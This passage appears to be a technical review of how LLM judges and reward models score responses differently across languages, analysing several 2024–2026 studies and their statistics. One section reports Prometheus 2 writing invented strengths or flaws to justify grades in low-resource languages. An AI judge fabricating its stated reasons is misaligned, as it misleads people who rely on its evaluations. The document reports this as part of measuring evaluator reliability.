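When a judge compares an English answer with a Korean one, its choice may depend on the language rather than the quality of the answers. In January 2026, *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues) tested seven judges for this bias: GPT-5.1, four open general-purpose models, and two models trained for judging, Prometheus 2 and the multilingual M-Prometheus. None was a trained reward model that returns a raw score.

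The researchers used MMMLU, a set of exam questions in English and 14 professional translations. For each of 11,478 questions, they had the judge choose between the correct option and a wrong one. One option was in English and the other in a second language, such as Korean. The question could be in either language, and so could the correct option, which gives four arrangements. They instructed the judge to ignore the language of the answers. They tested most judges with the options in both orders, but tested GPT-5.1 with only one order because of its cost, so a preference for the first or second position could have affected its results.

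The measure of preference is

preference for English = accuracy when the English option is correct − accuracy when the other option is correct.

If a judge is right 85% of the time when the correct option is in English and 75% of the time when it is in Korean, its preference for English is 10 points. If the English option is correct in half of all comparisons, the judge chooses it in 55% of them.

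Most judges favoured the English option when the question was in English, but the judges differed when it was in the other language. Aya-Expanse-32B still almost always favoured English, M-Prometheus almost always favoured the other language, and Prometheus 2's preference depended on which language it was.

The earlier distinction between a preference for English (e) and a mismatch penalty (m) helps explain these patterns. The measured preference is e + m with an English question and e − m with a Korean one.

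A judge like Aya, with a positive result in both cases, has a stronger preference for English answers (e) than for answers in the question's language (m). It favours English answers whatever the question's language. M-Prometheus's preference mostly switches with the question's language, so its m is larger than its e. It is better described as favouring answers that match the question than as favouring languages other than English. Here, that preference went against the instructions.

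Averaging the two preferences cancels m and leaves e. Zhou, Luo and colleagues call this average the answer effect and found it positive in most cases, so an unendorsed preference for English remains after the mismatch between question and answer is cancelled. They also report that this preference persists among answers that are equally predictable to the judge.

They conclude that the language of the answer matters more than that of the question. In the mixed-language test, the two effects measure different things. The answer effect is a preference for one option, while the question effect is the change in accuracy when the question is in a language other than English. The question effect was negative for every judge in Portuguese and French, which means the judges were more accurate with questions in those languages.

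The researchers drew the same conclusion from an experiment in which both options were in the same language. That evidence is less reliable because the labels on the published formulas for the two effects appear to be swapped.

When the question and both options were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of them did little better than guessing. Resource level does not fully explain this order, since the judges did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese. The gaps between languages were smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology and business. Similarly, performance on M-RewardBench dropped least on reasoning items.

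Yin's study also used a different test of language preference and found no general preference for English. Four judges compared the better response from an LLMBar pair with its Chinese translation and called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases. When they picked one, all four picked the Chinese version more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the clearest preference, choosing Chinese in 15.0% of cases and English in 2.6%.

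The two findings are compatible. Zhou, Luo and colleagues allowed no ties, so a judge that could not determine the answer had to choose on some other basis, which could be language. Yin's judges did not have to choose. Yin also tested only Chinese, while the other study included languages in which some judges barely functioned. And because the Chinese version in Yin's test was always the translated one, a preference for translated text could look like a preference for Chinese.

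*CroCo* provides the closest evidence on mixed-language comparisons by a trained reward model. It used Skywork's scores to form mixed-language pairs covering English and six other Western European languages. Each language supplied chosen and rejected responses at similar rates, so the scores did not simply favour English. However, the responses were not translations of one another, so the similar rates could also have arisen if the policy wrote better answers in English and the reward model scored English too low.

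## Do evaluators give the same raw score in every language

Raw scores change with language, but researchers report different changes. Some find higher scores in low-resource languages, some find lower ones, and others find that scores move toward the middle. Much of the disagreement may come from which responses each team scored. Bad responses often score higher outside English, and good ones may score lower, though there is less evidence about good responses.

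### Higher, lower or closer to the middle

Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2024) tested LLM judges in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* and found them too generous. Later papers describe the result in two ways. Son and colleagues say the judges often gave higher scores to responses in low-resource languages, while Fu and Liu say the judges tended to give higher scores than human annotators did. The second claim doesn't imply that scores are inconsistent across languages, because a judge could be too generous by the same amount in every language.

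*Fairness or Fluency?*, by Zhou, Luo and colleagues, makes the opposite claim, that judges tend to give lower scores to text in low-resource languages. It cites four papers for this but gives no figures. In one of the four, Fu and Liu found that judges' verdicts agreed less across languages when the languages were low-resource, but they did not show that the scores were lower. Their average grades combine all the languages in a task, so they do not show which languages scored low. The other three papers are by teams led by Sumanth Doddapaneni, Shreyansh Padarha and Fahim Faisal. Faisal's is about detecting toxicity in dialects, where a low score does not necessarily mean a harsh judgment.

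Fu and Liu's study may have found lower scores in low-resource languages because it used only correct answers. These deserve a 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, so any mistake by the judge lowers the grade. A judge that reads Telugu poorly would make more mistakes in Telugu and give correct Telugu answers lower grades, even with no bias against the language. The same judge would give wrong Telugu answers higher grades, because any mistake about an answer that deserves a 1 raises its grade.

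Son and colleagues observed both effects. They scored MM-Eval's intact and scrambled reading tests in 122 languages and plotted the average score of each kind for the judges GPT-4 and Prometheus 2 and the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B. Scores for scrambled tests tended to be higher in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, while scores for intact tests tended to be lower. This compression would explain how one team could report generosity and another severity, if the first looked mainly at bad responses and the second at good ones.

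The size of the effect depended on the evaluator. The Language Consistency Index divides the average score gap between good and bad responses across languages by the largest gap in any language. The proprietary judges scored near or above 0.8, while the open judges and the reward models rarely exceeded 0.6. If an evaluator separates good and bad responses by 3 points in its best language, an index of 0.6 means it separates them by 1.8 points on average. Sampling error lowers the index, so the best proprietary judges may have been more consistent than 0.8 suggests, but it is unlikely to explain a score of 0.6.

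The task probably made the compression stronger. A scrambled test combines a passage with a question about something else, and each part is fluent on its own. An evaluator that cannot read the language has almost no way to tell the two versions apart, so it will give both about the same score. Prometheus 2 sometimes invented strengths or flaws to justify such scores. In ordinary use, bad responses often have other visible faults, such as being too short or refusing a harmless request. The result may therefore reflect reading ability in very low-resource languages more than how an evaluator would score two replies in Greek.

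### Eight evaluators in 23 languages

Zhou and colleagues collected raw scores in 23 better-resourced languages. They took 100 items from each of M-RewardBench's four categories and scored each item's rejected response with four reward models and four LLM judges.

The judges' average grades ranged from 3.71 in Hindi to 3.20 in Italian, a difference of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Without Hindi, the highest average was 3.51, in Greek, and the range across the other 22 languages was 0.31. English averaged 3.25, close to the bottom, along with Czech, Spanish, Polish and French.

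Among the reward models, Greek had the highest average score, followed by Hebrew, Arabic, Hindi and Ukrainian. English had the lowest. Greek and English differed by 1.08 standardised units. Zhou and colleagues say that they standardised the scores within each category, but the published figures fit a different procedure, in which each model's 92 averages (23 languages in four categories) have a standard deviation of 1. Because averages vary much less than individual response scores, one unit is well below one standard deviation of the response scores.

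The share of variation in individual scores that goes with language is easier to interpret. For 23 languages and n scores, it follows from the F statistic that Zhou and colleagues report for each evaluator:

share = 22F / (22F + n − 23).

The table below gives this share and each evaluator's average over the four categories. The judges' averages are grades from 1 to 5, and the reward models' averages are in standardised units.

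| Evaluator | Type | Highest language | Lowest language | Rank of English | Variation that goes with language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-32B | Judge | Hindi (4.32) | English (3.84) | 23rd | 0.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Judge | Hindi (3.57) | English (2.97) | 23rd | 1.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Judge | Hebrew (3.84) | German (3.23) | 19th | 1.2% |
| M-Prometheus-14B | Judge | Hindi (3.18) | Italian (2.50) | 4th | 1.3% |
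| Skywork-LLaMA-8B | Reward model | Greek (0.76) | English (−1.24) | 23rd | 6.5% |
| BTRM-Qwen-2-7B | Reward model | Greek (0.33) | Chinese (−0.81) | 22nd | 2.0% |
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | Reward model | Hebrew (0.93) | French (−0.67) | 19th | 1.7% |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | Reward model | Korean (0.55) | Indonesian (−0.40) | 16th | 1.0% |

Language accounts for only a small part of the variation in scores because the responses themselves differ so much. That small part can still matter, because a shift that favours one language on every item adds up over thousands of items, while differences between individual responses average out.

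The table also shows that the reward models rank English last overall only because Skywork-LLaMA scored it far below every other language. Without that model, English would rank third from the bottom, above Indonesian and French. Most of the eight evaluators score English low, but only three score it lowest.

The clearest exception is M-Prometheus, the only one of the eight trained specifically for multilingual evaluation. It graded English responses higher than those in 19 other languages and ranked Arabic fourth from the bottom. It also had the widest range of the four judges, 0.68 points, so its multilingual training did not make its grades uniform across languages.

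Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern of score shifts across languages differs between evaluators. They correlated each pair of evaluators' average scores by language and found a correlation of 0.59 for URM and Skywork-LLaMA, which share an underlying language model. Most correlations between model families were weaker, and some were near zero. They argue that the evaluators still agree on the extremes, with Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic in the top quarter for nearly every one. Their own averages support this only partly, since Hebrew ranks seventh and Arabic ninth for the judges as a group.

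Differences between languages also depend on the category. On safety items, where a high score for a rejected response often means approval of something harmful, the reward models were most lenient in Greek and strictest in English. The LLM judges showed no such clear pattern, averaging 2.59 in English, 2.54 in Hebrew, 2.50 in Arabic and 2.91 in Hindi, which was again the highest. M-Prometheus was much stricter in Arabic than in English, at 1.67 against 2.43. A developer who uses an LLM judge as a safety filter may therefore find it more lenient than in English for some languages and stricter for others.

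### Does the score rise as resources fall?

Zhou and colleagues compared the reward models' average score in each language with that language's share of web pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web text. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was −0.81, and the Pearson correlation was −0.58. Languages with less web text tended to get higher scores, though the relationship was not linear. The correlation was weaker for the judges.

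The relationship depends on how one measures resources. The paper also sorts the languages into resource classes taken from M-RewardBench, and some of the languages that contribute most to the pattern are in an unexpected class. Hindi, Arabic and Persian count as high-resource, although reward models scored all three leniently. Indonesian counts as mid-resource but tied with Chinese for the second-lowest reward average. The six mid-resource languages average 0.15 units and the 17 high-resource ones −0.05, which is a difference in the expected direction but small compared with the differences within each class.

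None of the 23 languages is in the low-resource class, so the experiment provides little evidence about the languages where Son and colleagues saw the strongest compression. "Lower-resource" in the paper's title refers to languages such as Greek and Hebrew, which have fewer resources than English or French but more than Amharic or Yoruba.

Writing system is another possible explanation, but it cannot be the whole explanation either. The five languages with the highest average rewards all use non-Latin scripts, but so do Chinese and Japanese, which scored below the average across languages.

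To see whether stronger models have the same problem, Zhou and colleagues tested two newer judges on the safety items and on Chat-Hard, a category of chat items with bad responses that are hard to spot. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest language averages:

| Judge | Category | Range on the 1–5 scale | Correlation with web share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Safety | 0.63 | −0.58 |
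| GPT-4.1-mini | Chat-Hard | 0.55 | −0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | Safety | 1.28 | −0.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | Chat-Hard | 0.71 | −0.73 |

English was among the three lowest languages in every row, and Hindi and Hebrew were among the three highest. Qwen3-32B still showed the shift when it wrote out its reasoning before grading. Its range on safety items was larger than those of the four original judges, which were at most 0.97.

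The paper calls these two "frontier judges", but both are small models from 2025 and neither was near the frontier by late 2026. The results show that the shift was not limited to the first eight evaluators, but not whether the strongest current models have it.

A preference for machine-translated text could partly explain the low English average, but it could not easily explain why Greek scores so far above French.

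### Offset or compression?

The raw-score analysis covers only rejected responses, so it can't be used to distinguish an offset from compression. A developer can correct an offset in Hindi by subtracting a constant. But if Hindi scores are compressed, subtracting the average shift of the rejected responses would push good Hindi responses even further below their English counterparts.

The spread of scores from item to item was widest in English (5.92) and among the narrowest in Hindi (4.70). An offset alone would leave the spread unchanged, so something else must also differ. If compression caused the whole difference in spread, Hindi's slope relative to English would be about 0.79.

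The four categories provide another test. Compression should raise scores most where they are lowest in English. The reward models' averages fit this prediction:

| Rejected responses | English | Hindi | Greek | Rise in Hindi | Rise in Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −2.15 | −1.02 | −0.69 | 1.13 | 1.46 |
| Chat-Hard | −0.82 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 1.62 |
| Reasoning | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
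| Chat | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.23 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

In each of the four reward models, scores for Hindi rose more in both low-scoring categories than in either high-scoring one. Skywork-Gemma's reasoning scores were lower in Hindi than in English.

Fitting a line through the four Hindi averages gives

Hindi = 0.56 + 0.64 × English.

The line here has a slope below 1 and an offset. It predicts that responses scoring above about 1.5 units in English would score lower in Hindi. Many chosen responses may lie in that range, but this extrapolates well beyond the four points the line is based on. The categories also differ in content. Reasoning items contain a lot of code and mathematics, which change little in translation, so a small shift there is consistent with either explanation. The contrast between Chat and Chat-Hard is more convincing because both are mostly ordinary prose.

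The judges do not fit the pattern. They gave the safety responses their lowest English grades, but their Hindi grades for these responses were only 0.32 points higher, compared with 0.75 on Chat-Hard and 0.42 on Chat. The top of the scale may have limited some of these shifts. Zhou and colleagues chose rejected responses partly to avoid this limit, yet Aya gave the rejected chat responses average grades between 4.4 and 4.7 in every language.

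### What the accuracy figures add

Pairwise accuracy is also informative, because a pure offset cannot change it. In Zhou and colleagues' table, only BTRM exceeded 90% when averaged over chat and safety items in all languages, and the other three reward models averaged between 83% and 89%. These results are less reassuring than the paper's emphasis on accuracy being high and stable, often above 90%, even where raw scores shift. The judges' figures of 80% to 88% are probably too high, because the table counts a tie as correct, so a judge that gave every response a 4 would be 100% accurate.

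The most striking case is URM on chat items, where accuracy was 97% in English and 56% in Hebrew, barely better than guessing. URM scored the rejected responses 0.85 units higher in Hebrew than in English. If the chosen responses had risen by the same amount on every item, accuracy would have stayed at 97%, so many of them must have risen less than their rejected counterparts or fallen. The shift in Hebrew is therefore more than a constant offset, at least for this model and category.

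Skywork-LLaMA shows a milder version of this pattern. Its accuracy on chat items was 99% in English, 85% in Greek, 83% in Hindi and 74% in Hebrew. Across the 23 languages, it tended to be less accurate where it scored rejected responses higher, with correlations of about −0.4 for chat and −0.5 for safety. Without English, these weaken to −0.3 and −0.4. Compression would produce such a link by making reversals easier, but so could larger item-by-language interactions in the same languages.

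Skywork-LLaMA is also one of the three evaluators that Son and colleagues plotted, so it has scored both kinds of response, although on a different task. On that task, good responses scored lower in lower-resource languages. Together, these results make it likely that compression contributes to the reward models' shifts. It probably does not explain all of them, because compression alone would be unlikely to raise scores on the high-scoring chat items as well.

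Scoring the chosen responses would largely settle the question. Suppose that a reward model gives chosen responses an average of 6 in English and rejected ones an average of −2, and that the rejected responses rise to 0 in Hindi. The average for the chosen Hindi responses then separates the explanations:

- **8 points.** They rose as much as the rejected ones, so the shift is an offset of 2 points.
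- **4 points.** They fell as much as the rejected ones rose. The gap has halved and the midpoint has not moved.
- **6.5 points.** Both effects are present. The gap has shrunk from 8 to 6.5, which gives a slope of 0.81, and the midpoint has risen by 1.25 points.

This would take little extra work, because Zhou and colleagues needed scores for both responses to calculate accuracy. For the chat and safety items, a table of average scores for the chosen responses would be enough. The table would not rule out an effect of machine translation, which requires the controls described earlier.

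### When only the response changes language

Zhang and colleagues, the CARB team, took 100 items per language from CARB's section on everyday cultural knowledge. They translated each response into ten languages, left the prompt unchanged, and compared each translation's raw score with that of the response in the prompt's language.

Consistency varied widely between the five reward models and between prompt languages. Models that did better on CARB overall were generally more consistent. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which did best, gave fairly even scores for Chinese prompts. Two models with lower CARB scores, GRM-Llama3-8B and GRM-gemma2-2B, tended to score English higher.

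That lean need not conflict with the low English scores in the 23-language experiment, because the two designs measure different things. In CARB's test, the translated response no longer matches the prompt's language, and the penalty for that mismatch can be larger than the score shift between languages and reverse which language scores higher.

Suppose that a reward model gives Hindi responses a bonus of 1.5 points and takes off 2.5 points when the response is not in the prompt's language. The total effect of translating only the response is then:

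| Prompt | Translation of the response | Bonus | Mismatch penalty | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English to Hindi | +1.5 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| Hindi | Hindi to English | −1.5 | −2.5 | −4.0 |

With an English prompt, the model appears to penalize Hindi, although it gives Hindi responses a bonus of 1.5 points. Half the difference between the two changes, (−1.0 + 4.0) / 2, recovers this bonus. CARB has prompts in all ten languages, so the same calculation could be done for every pair of languages if the effects simply add up.

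The published consistency scores discard the sign of each difference, so they do not show which language scored higher. The penalty for replying in a different language from the prompt may also vary with the language. A reward model trained mostly on English might penalize an English reply to a Thai prompt less than a Thai reply to an English one, which would look like a preference for English.

Such differences in design can change the result considerably, as two studies of Aya-Expanse-32B show. When Zhou and colleagues had the model grade one conversation at a time, it gave rejected responses their lowest average score in English. When Zhou, Luo and colleagues had it choose between two exam answers in different languages, it almost always favoured the English one, even when the question was in the other language. A mismatch penalty cannot explain the preference in that case, because the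 English answer was the one that didn't match the question's language.

The two experiments differ in several other ways. One used long, mostly bad responses, with grading instructions in the language of the conversation. The other used short answers, one of them correct, with instructions in English. Aya might also treat English as a sign of quality only when it appears beside another language. Whatever the reason, a judge's average grade for a language on its own is a poor predictor of how that language will do in a mixed-language comparison.

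## Why scores shift with language

Nobody has yet isolated the cause of the shifts in raw scores. The most developed explanation, from Zhou and colleagues, is that evaluators give higher scores when they are less certain. However, their main measure of uncertainty is hard to separate from the number of tokens in a response, which is known to influence reward models. Other possible contributors are weaker comprehension outside English, preference data that is mostly in English, and translation artefacts.

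### Does uncertainty raise the score?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. It is 0 for a token the model was sure of, 0.69 for a probability of one half, and 2.3 for a probability of one tenth. The unit is the nat. For a response with tokens t₁ to t_T and an instruction c, Zhou and colleagues add up the values:

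NLL = −Σ log P(t_j | c, t₁, …, t_(j−1)).

They calculated this total with the language model underlying each reward model. Because the responses are parallel, they read a higher total as a sign that the language, not the material, is harder for the model. They hypothesize that a model has a less strict standard for good text in a language it knows less well, so it gives the same response a higher score in that language.

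Across the 23 languages, average NLL and average reward had a Spearman correlation of +0.81 when the researchers pooled four reward models and four benchmark categories. The correlations were weaker and less consistent in the 16 separate combinations of model and category, averaging 0.38 and ranging from −0.66 (Skywork-Gemma on reasoning) to +0.86 (BTRM on Chat-Hard). Nine were significantly positive, one was significantly negative, and six were not significant. No single model reached +0.81 across the categories, and URM's +0.35 was not significant. Pooling averages out differences between models, which makes a shared tendency easier to see, but a developer usually relies on one reward model.

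Zhou and colleagues then asked whether uncertainty accounts for the whole effect of language. They fitted three regressions, where γ(L) is a separate constant for each language:

1. score = β₀ + β₁ × NLL + error
2. score = β₀ + γ(L) + error
3. score = β₀ + β₁ × NLL + γ(L) + error

If uncertainty explained everything, the third would fit no better than the first. Four of the 16 runs show how much the results vary:

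| Reward model and category | Variance explained by NLL | By language | By both | Added by language after NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM, reasoning | 21.9% | 0.7% | 24.6% | 2.6% |
| URM, safety | 11.5% | 2.4% | 12.4% | 1.0% |
| URM, Chat-Hard | 9.7% | 3.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| Skywork-LLaMA, Chat-Hard | 1.4% | 16.5% | 20.5% | 19.1% |

Averaged over all 16 runs, language adds 4.6 percentage points after NLL. Meaningless labels for 23 groups would add about 1 point by chance. Language adds roughly that much for URM on safety, the only run without a significant improvement.

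In seven runs, including the last two in the table, language explains more after the adjustment for NLL than before it. This happens because the third regression estimates the effect of NLL from differences between responses in the same language. The relationship between NLL and score within a language is often the opposite of the relationship between languages, so the adjustment widens the score gap between languages rather than narrowing it.

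The researchers' separate regressions within each language show this directly. The table gives the average standardised slope over the 23 languages, and a positive number means that responses with a higher NLL scored higher:

| Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Skywork-Gemma | −0.09 | −0.88 | 1.97 | 0.72 |
| Skywork-LLaMA | −0.92 | −1.73 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
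| URM | −1.38 | −1.33 | 0.37 | 1.12 |

For URM, the slope was significantly negative in all 23 languages on Chat-Hard and significantly positive in all 23 on safety. Zhou and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about individual responses cannot be the only driver. That seems right, but these slopes are a poor test of the hypothesis because each extra token adds to the total NLL, so within one language NLL largely measures response length. Long bad answers may be worse than short ones in chat and better in reasoning.

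### The measure is close to a token count

Zhou and colleagues use the total rather than the average per token because the average could hide the extra uncertainty in an unfamiliar language. The same content is harder to predict in such a language, and the tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) also divides it into more pieces, so both the total and the number of tokens rise.

The average varies little in the paper's figures for LLaMA-3.1-8B, the model underlying URM. The last two columns below are calculations that are not in the paper. The token count is the total divided by the average per token, and the score is the mean of URM's four category averages.

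| Language | Total NLL | NLL per token | Implied tokens | URM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 9,441 | 33.97 | 278 | 0.93 |
| Hindi | 7,018 | 33.45 | 210 | 0.25 |
| Italian | 4,873 | 32.45 | 150 | −0.32 |
| Arabic | 4,853 | 31.55 | 154 | 0.26 |
| English | 3,603 | 33.52 | 107 | −0.30 |

Hebrew's total is 2.62 times English's, and it has 2.59 times as many tokens, so token count accounts for nearly all of the difference. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over LLaMA's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would give nearly the same ratio. Each token would add log(128,000) = 11.8 nats, for totals of about 3,280 in Hebrew and 1,260 in English.

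The published averages are also nearly three times what this uniform guess would give. A trained model should do far better than guessing, so something other than ordinary uncertainty must be inflating the numbers. Measuring in bits would not explain them either, because a uniform guess would give only 17 bits. One possible cause is an error in loading the model or formatting the text. Until somebody explains the values, they are weak evidence about how uncertain LLaMA is in any language.

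The problem may not affect every model. NLL totals for the Gemma model underlying Skywork-Gemma range only from 559 to 954. If Gemma splits English into about as many tokens as LLaMA does, its average is around 5 nats per token, which is at least better than guessing. Its correlation between NLL and score across languages is +0.51, which supports the uncertainty hypothesis better than the pooled figure does, although the same model has the −0.66 correlation on reasoning.

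Zhou and colleagues also argue that a text's total NLL depends only on the model and the text, not on how the tokeniser divides it. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, prove that this holds for a perfect model and show that it fails for real ones. They compared character strings that narrowly qualified for a tokeniser's vocabulary with similar strings that were narrowly excluded. In models with 850 million parameters, a string was about 2.7 times as probable when it had its own token as when it was split in two, a difference of about 1 nat. In an untrained model, each additional token adds about the logarithm of the vocabulary size to the total, as in the uniform guess above. Splitting a text into more tokens can therefore raise its total NLL even when the content is no harder.

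### Could length explain the shift?

If total NLL mostly reflects the number of tokens, its correlation with score could mean that reward models favour responses with more tokens. There is good evidence that length influences reward models in English. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), this usually happens because the chosen responses in preference data tend to be longer, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), correcting for length improved the accuracy of nearly all of 33 reward models on RewardBench.

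*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest match to the models that Zhou and colleagues tested. It studies four reward models trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork preference data, including one based on LLaMA-3.1-8B, along with three LLM judges. A language model rewrote answers to 100 English questions so that the versions differed mainly in wordiness. The paper reports a modest 60.1% preference for the wordier version.

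Newer reward models can be biased against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models correct solutions to school mathematics problems in a concise version of about 170 words and a wordy one of about 480. An older model, based on the small language model DeBERTa, scored the correct solution above a wrong one more often when the correct one was wordy. Several newer models did so less often when it was wordy, probably because their developers had tried to remove the preference for length and overcorrected. If length explains why scores shift with language, the direction of the shift could therefore differ between reward models.

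An explanation based on length also has to specify the unit. Fein and colleagues report words, Bharadwaj and colleagues count tokens in the training data, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters. In English these measures rise and fall together, so the choice hardly matters, but translation can change them by different amounts. According to *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026), earlier research found that token counts vary between 2-fold and 15-fold across languages. A Hebrew response with 2.6 times as many tokens as the English one may contain fewer words. The English studies cannot show whether a reward model would treat it as a longer answer.

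Token count does not explain URM's scores well. Arabic and Italian have nearly the same number of tokens, but their scores differ by 0.58, more than a third of URM's range across the 23 languages. Italian has 40% more tokens than English but scores about the same. These comparisons are equally strong evidence against an explanation based on total NLL, which is almost identical for Arabic and Italian.

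Token count remains a plausible alternative to uncertainty as an explanation, because both are tied to a language's resource level. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models on five subjects and found in all 50 regressions that accuracy was lower in languages with more tokens per word. It warns that this probably reflects training data as well as tokenisation, since tokenisers learn fewer long pieces in languages with little text. A correlation across 23 languages cannot separate causes that are so closely linked.

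### Measures that do not use token probabilities

Zhou and colleagues anticipated doubts about NLL and repeated the analysis with three other measures, all of which also correlated with score across languages:

| Evaluator | Measure of uncertainty | Correlation across languages | Correlation across items |
|---|---|---|---|
| URM | Disagreement between attribute heads | +0.73 | +0.92 |
| URM | Predictive variance | +0.43 | +0.58 |
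| Qwen-2.5-72B | Semantic entropy | +0.68 | +0.19 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Semantic entropy | +0.65 | +0.24 |

This is a partial answer to the token-count objection. The measures differ in how convincing they are.

URM rates five attributes of a response and combines the ratings into a score. Zhou and colleagues treat the spread of the five ratings as disagreement, as if five models had estimated the same quantity, but each rating describes a different attribute. If one attribute were helpfulness and another verbosity, a helpful, short answer would have a large spread even without any uncertainty. The spread can also grow simply because the score does. If one response gets exactly twice the rating of another on every attribute, both its score and its spread are twice as large. The correlation of +0.92 between score and spread across items suggests a link of this kind.

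Predictive variance is closer to the usual meaning of "uncertainty", because URM also estimates how much each rating could vary. Predictive variance's correlation of +0.43 is only just significant with 23 languages.

Semantic entropy is the best of the three measures. The researchers sampled five written judgments of each response, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated

entropy = −Σ p_k log p_k,

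where p_k is the share of judgments in group k. Five judgments with the same meaning give 0, a three–two split gives 0.67, and five different ones give 1.61. The measure reflects real disagreement, and the languages in which the two judges disagreed with themselves most did tend to get higher grades. It applies only to LLM judges, though, and the reward models had the stronger link between resource level and score.

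Even a perfect measure would leave the result ambiguous, because all the scored responses are rejected ones. When a judge is unsure about a terrible response and gives it some 3s among the 1s, the average grade and the entropy both rise. The result could therefore mean that uncertainty makes evaluators more lenient with everything, as the hypothesis says, or that it moves all scores towards the middle.

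### Judges that prefer predictable text

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested the opposite idea, that judges favour English answers because English is more predictable to them. They measured preference as the difference between the judge's log-probabilities of choosing the first and second options. They measured predictability by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

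A model may assign a low probability to a correct exam answer only because it would have worded the answer differently. The researchers therefore collected each judge's own answer to the question and had GPT-4.1 write both options in that style. They calculated perplexity only over the words that expressed the answer. They also removed questions that nobody could answer without seeing the options, such as "Which of the following is true?"

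Judges mildly preferred the more predictable option. Preference correlated with the difference in log perplexity at about −0.3 to −0.4, so that difference explains about 9% to 16% of the variance in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus preferred an English option more strongly when the alternative was Chinese than when it was also English. Adding language to a regression on perplexity improved the fit, with the largest improvement for low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

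The researchers conclude that low perplexity cannot fully explain language bias. They acknowledge that their perplexity data are noisy, which could exaggerate the role of language because some of the effect of an imprecisely measured control can be attributed to language instead. Perplexity is also a per-token average, and that kind of measure stayed flat across languages for LLaMA. If a Yoruba answer has many more tokens, the average would not reflect the larger total. However, some of the preference for predictable text may be legitimate, because a judge model that can answer a question correctly will usually assign lower perplexity to the right answer than to the wrong one.

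One study thus links higher scores to less predictable text, while the other links preference to more predictable text. Both can be true because one compares languages and the other compares options. Some invented numbers show how:

| Response | NLL | Score |
|---|---|---|
| English, first | 100 | 2 |
| English, second | 200 | 1 |
| Hindi, first | 300 | 3 |
| Hindi, second | 400 | 2 |

A reward model can score more predictable responses higher within each language, yet the pattern can reverse across languages. For example, Hindi responses could have both a higher average negative log-likelihood (NLL), meaning they are less predictable, and a higher average score. Zhou and colleagues found cases of this, including URM on Chat-Hard, where higher NLL went with lower scores within every language but the correlation across languages was +0.50.

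This does not fully reconcile the studies. A judge with a bonus for Hindi should also favour Hindi over English in a direct comparison, but most judges favoured English. The difference between the tasks may explain the remaining discrepancy, as it may explain Aya's opposite results in the two experiments.

Fein and colleagues also found only a weak link between predictability and reward. They used ten language models to measure the per-byte predictability of 4,800 responses, taking each model's measurement relative to those of the others. The correlations with five reward models' scores averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, although some pairs of models reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. Predictability is therefore unlikely to drive reward scores in general, even if it matters for particular models.

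### Weaker comprehension

An evaluator that is weak in a language will misjudge both good and bad responses, which moves average scores towards the middle. Son and colleagues found two kinds of fabrication in the explanations Prometheus 2 wrote for its grades on MM-Eval's reading tests.

In one case, the judge gave an intact English test a 5 and called its question "clear, focused, and directly related to the content", but gave the Malayalam version a 1 and said the question was disconnected from the passage. In the other case, it correctly gave a scrambled English test a 1 because the question did not relate to the passage, but gave the Amharic version a 5 and praised the passage for supporting a clear question.

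Both grades moved from one end of the scale to the other, so averages near the middle can come from extreme grades. If a judge misread a quarter of all tests and gave them the opposite grade, intact tests would average 4 and scrambled ones 2. A judge that gave every intact test a 4 and every scrambled one a 2 would have the same averages, but its grades would vary much less from item to item. In the 23-language experiment, reward scores varied less in Persian and Hindi than in English, which fits weaker reactions to quality better than frequent complete misreadings.

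The loss used to train reward models also favours smaller score gaps between responses when it is hard to tell which is better. If a model can pick the better response with probability p, the gap that minimises the expected loss is log(p / (1 − p)). This is 2.9 points when the model is right 95% of the time but only 0.8 when it is right 70% of the time. A model that is worse at telling good responses from bad in Hebrew should therefore give smaller gaps there, provided it trained on enough Hebrew pairs or learned from English to give smaller gaps when quality is hard to judge and does the same in Hebrew. URM is an extreme example of a model that is unreliable in Hebrew, with near-chance accuracy on Hebrew chat items.

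Poor comprehension is a less convincing explanation for score differences between languages that evaluators handle well. These models handle both French and English easily, yet Skywork-LLaMA scored rejected English responses far below rejected French ones. The quoted explanations are also only examples, and Son and colleagues say such inventions were frequent but do not count them. A judge's written reasons may also not be what determined its grade.

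### The language mix of preference data

Training on pairs does not constrain the offset between languages, so a mostly English dataset does not directly teach a reward model to score English lower, but it could do so indirectly. Training on English pairs lowers the scores of English responses with typical faults. If this learning carries over only partly to Greek, the same faults will lower scores less in Greek, and bad responses will score higher there than in English. Good responses should then score lower in Greek, because the model also learned their merits mainly from English.

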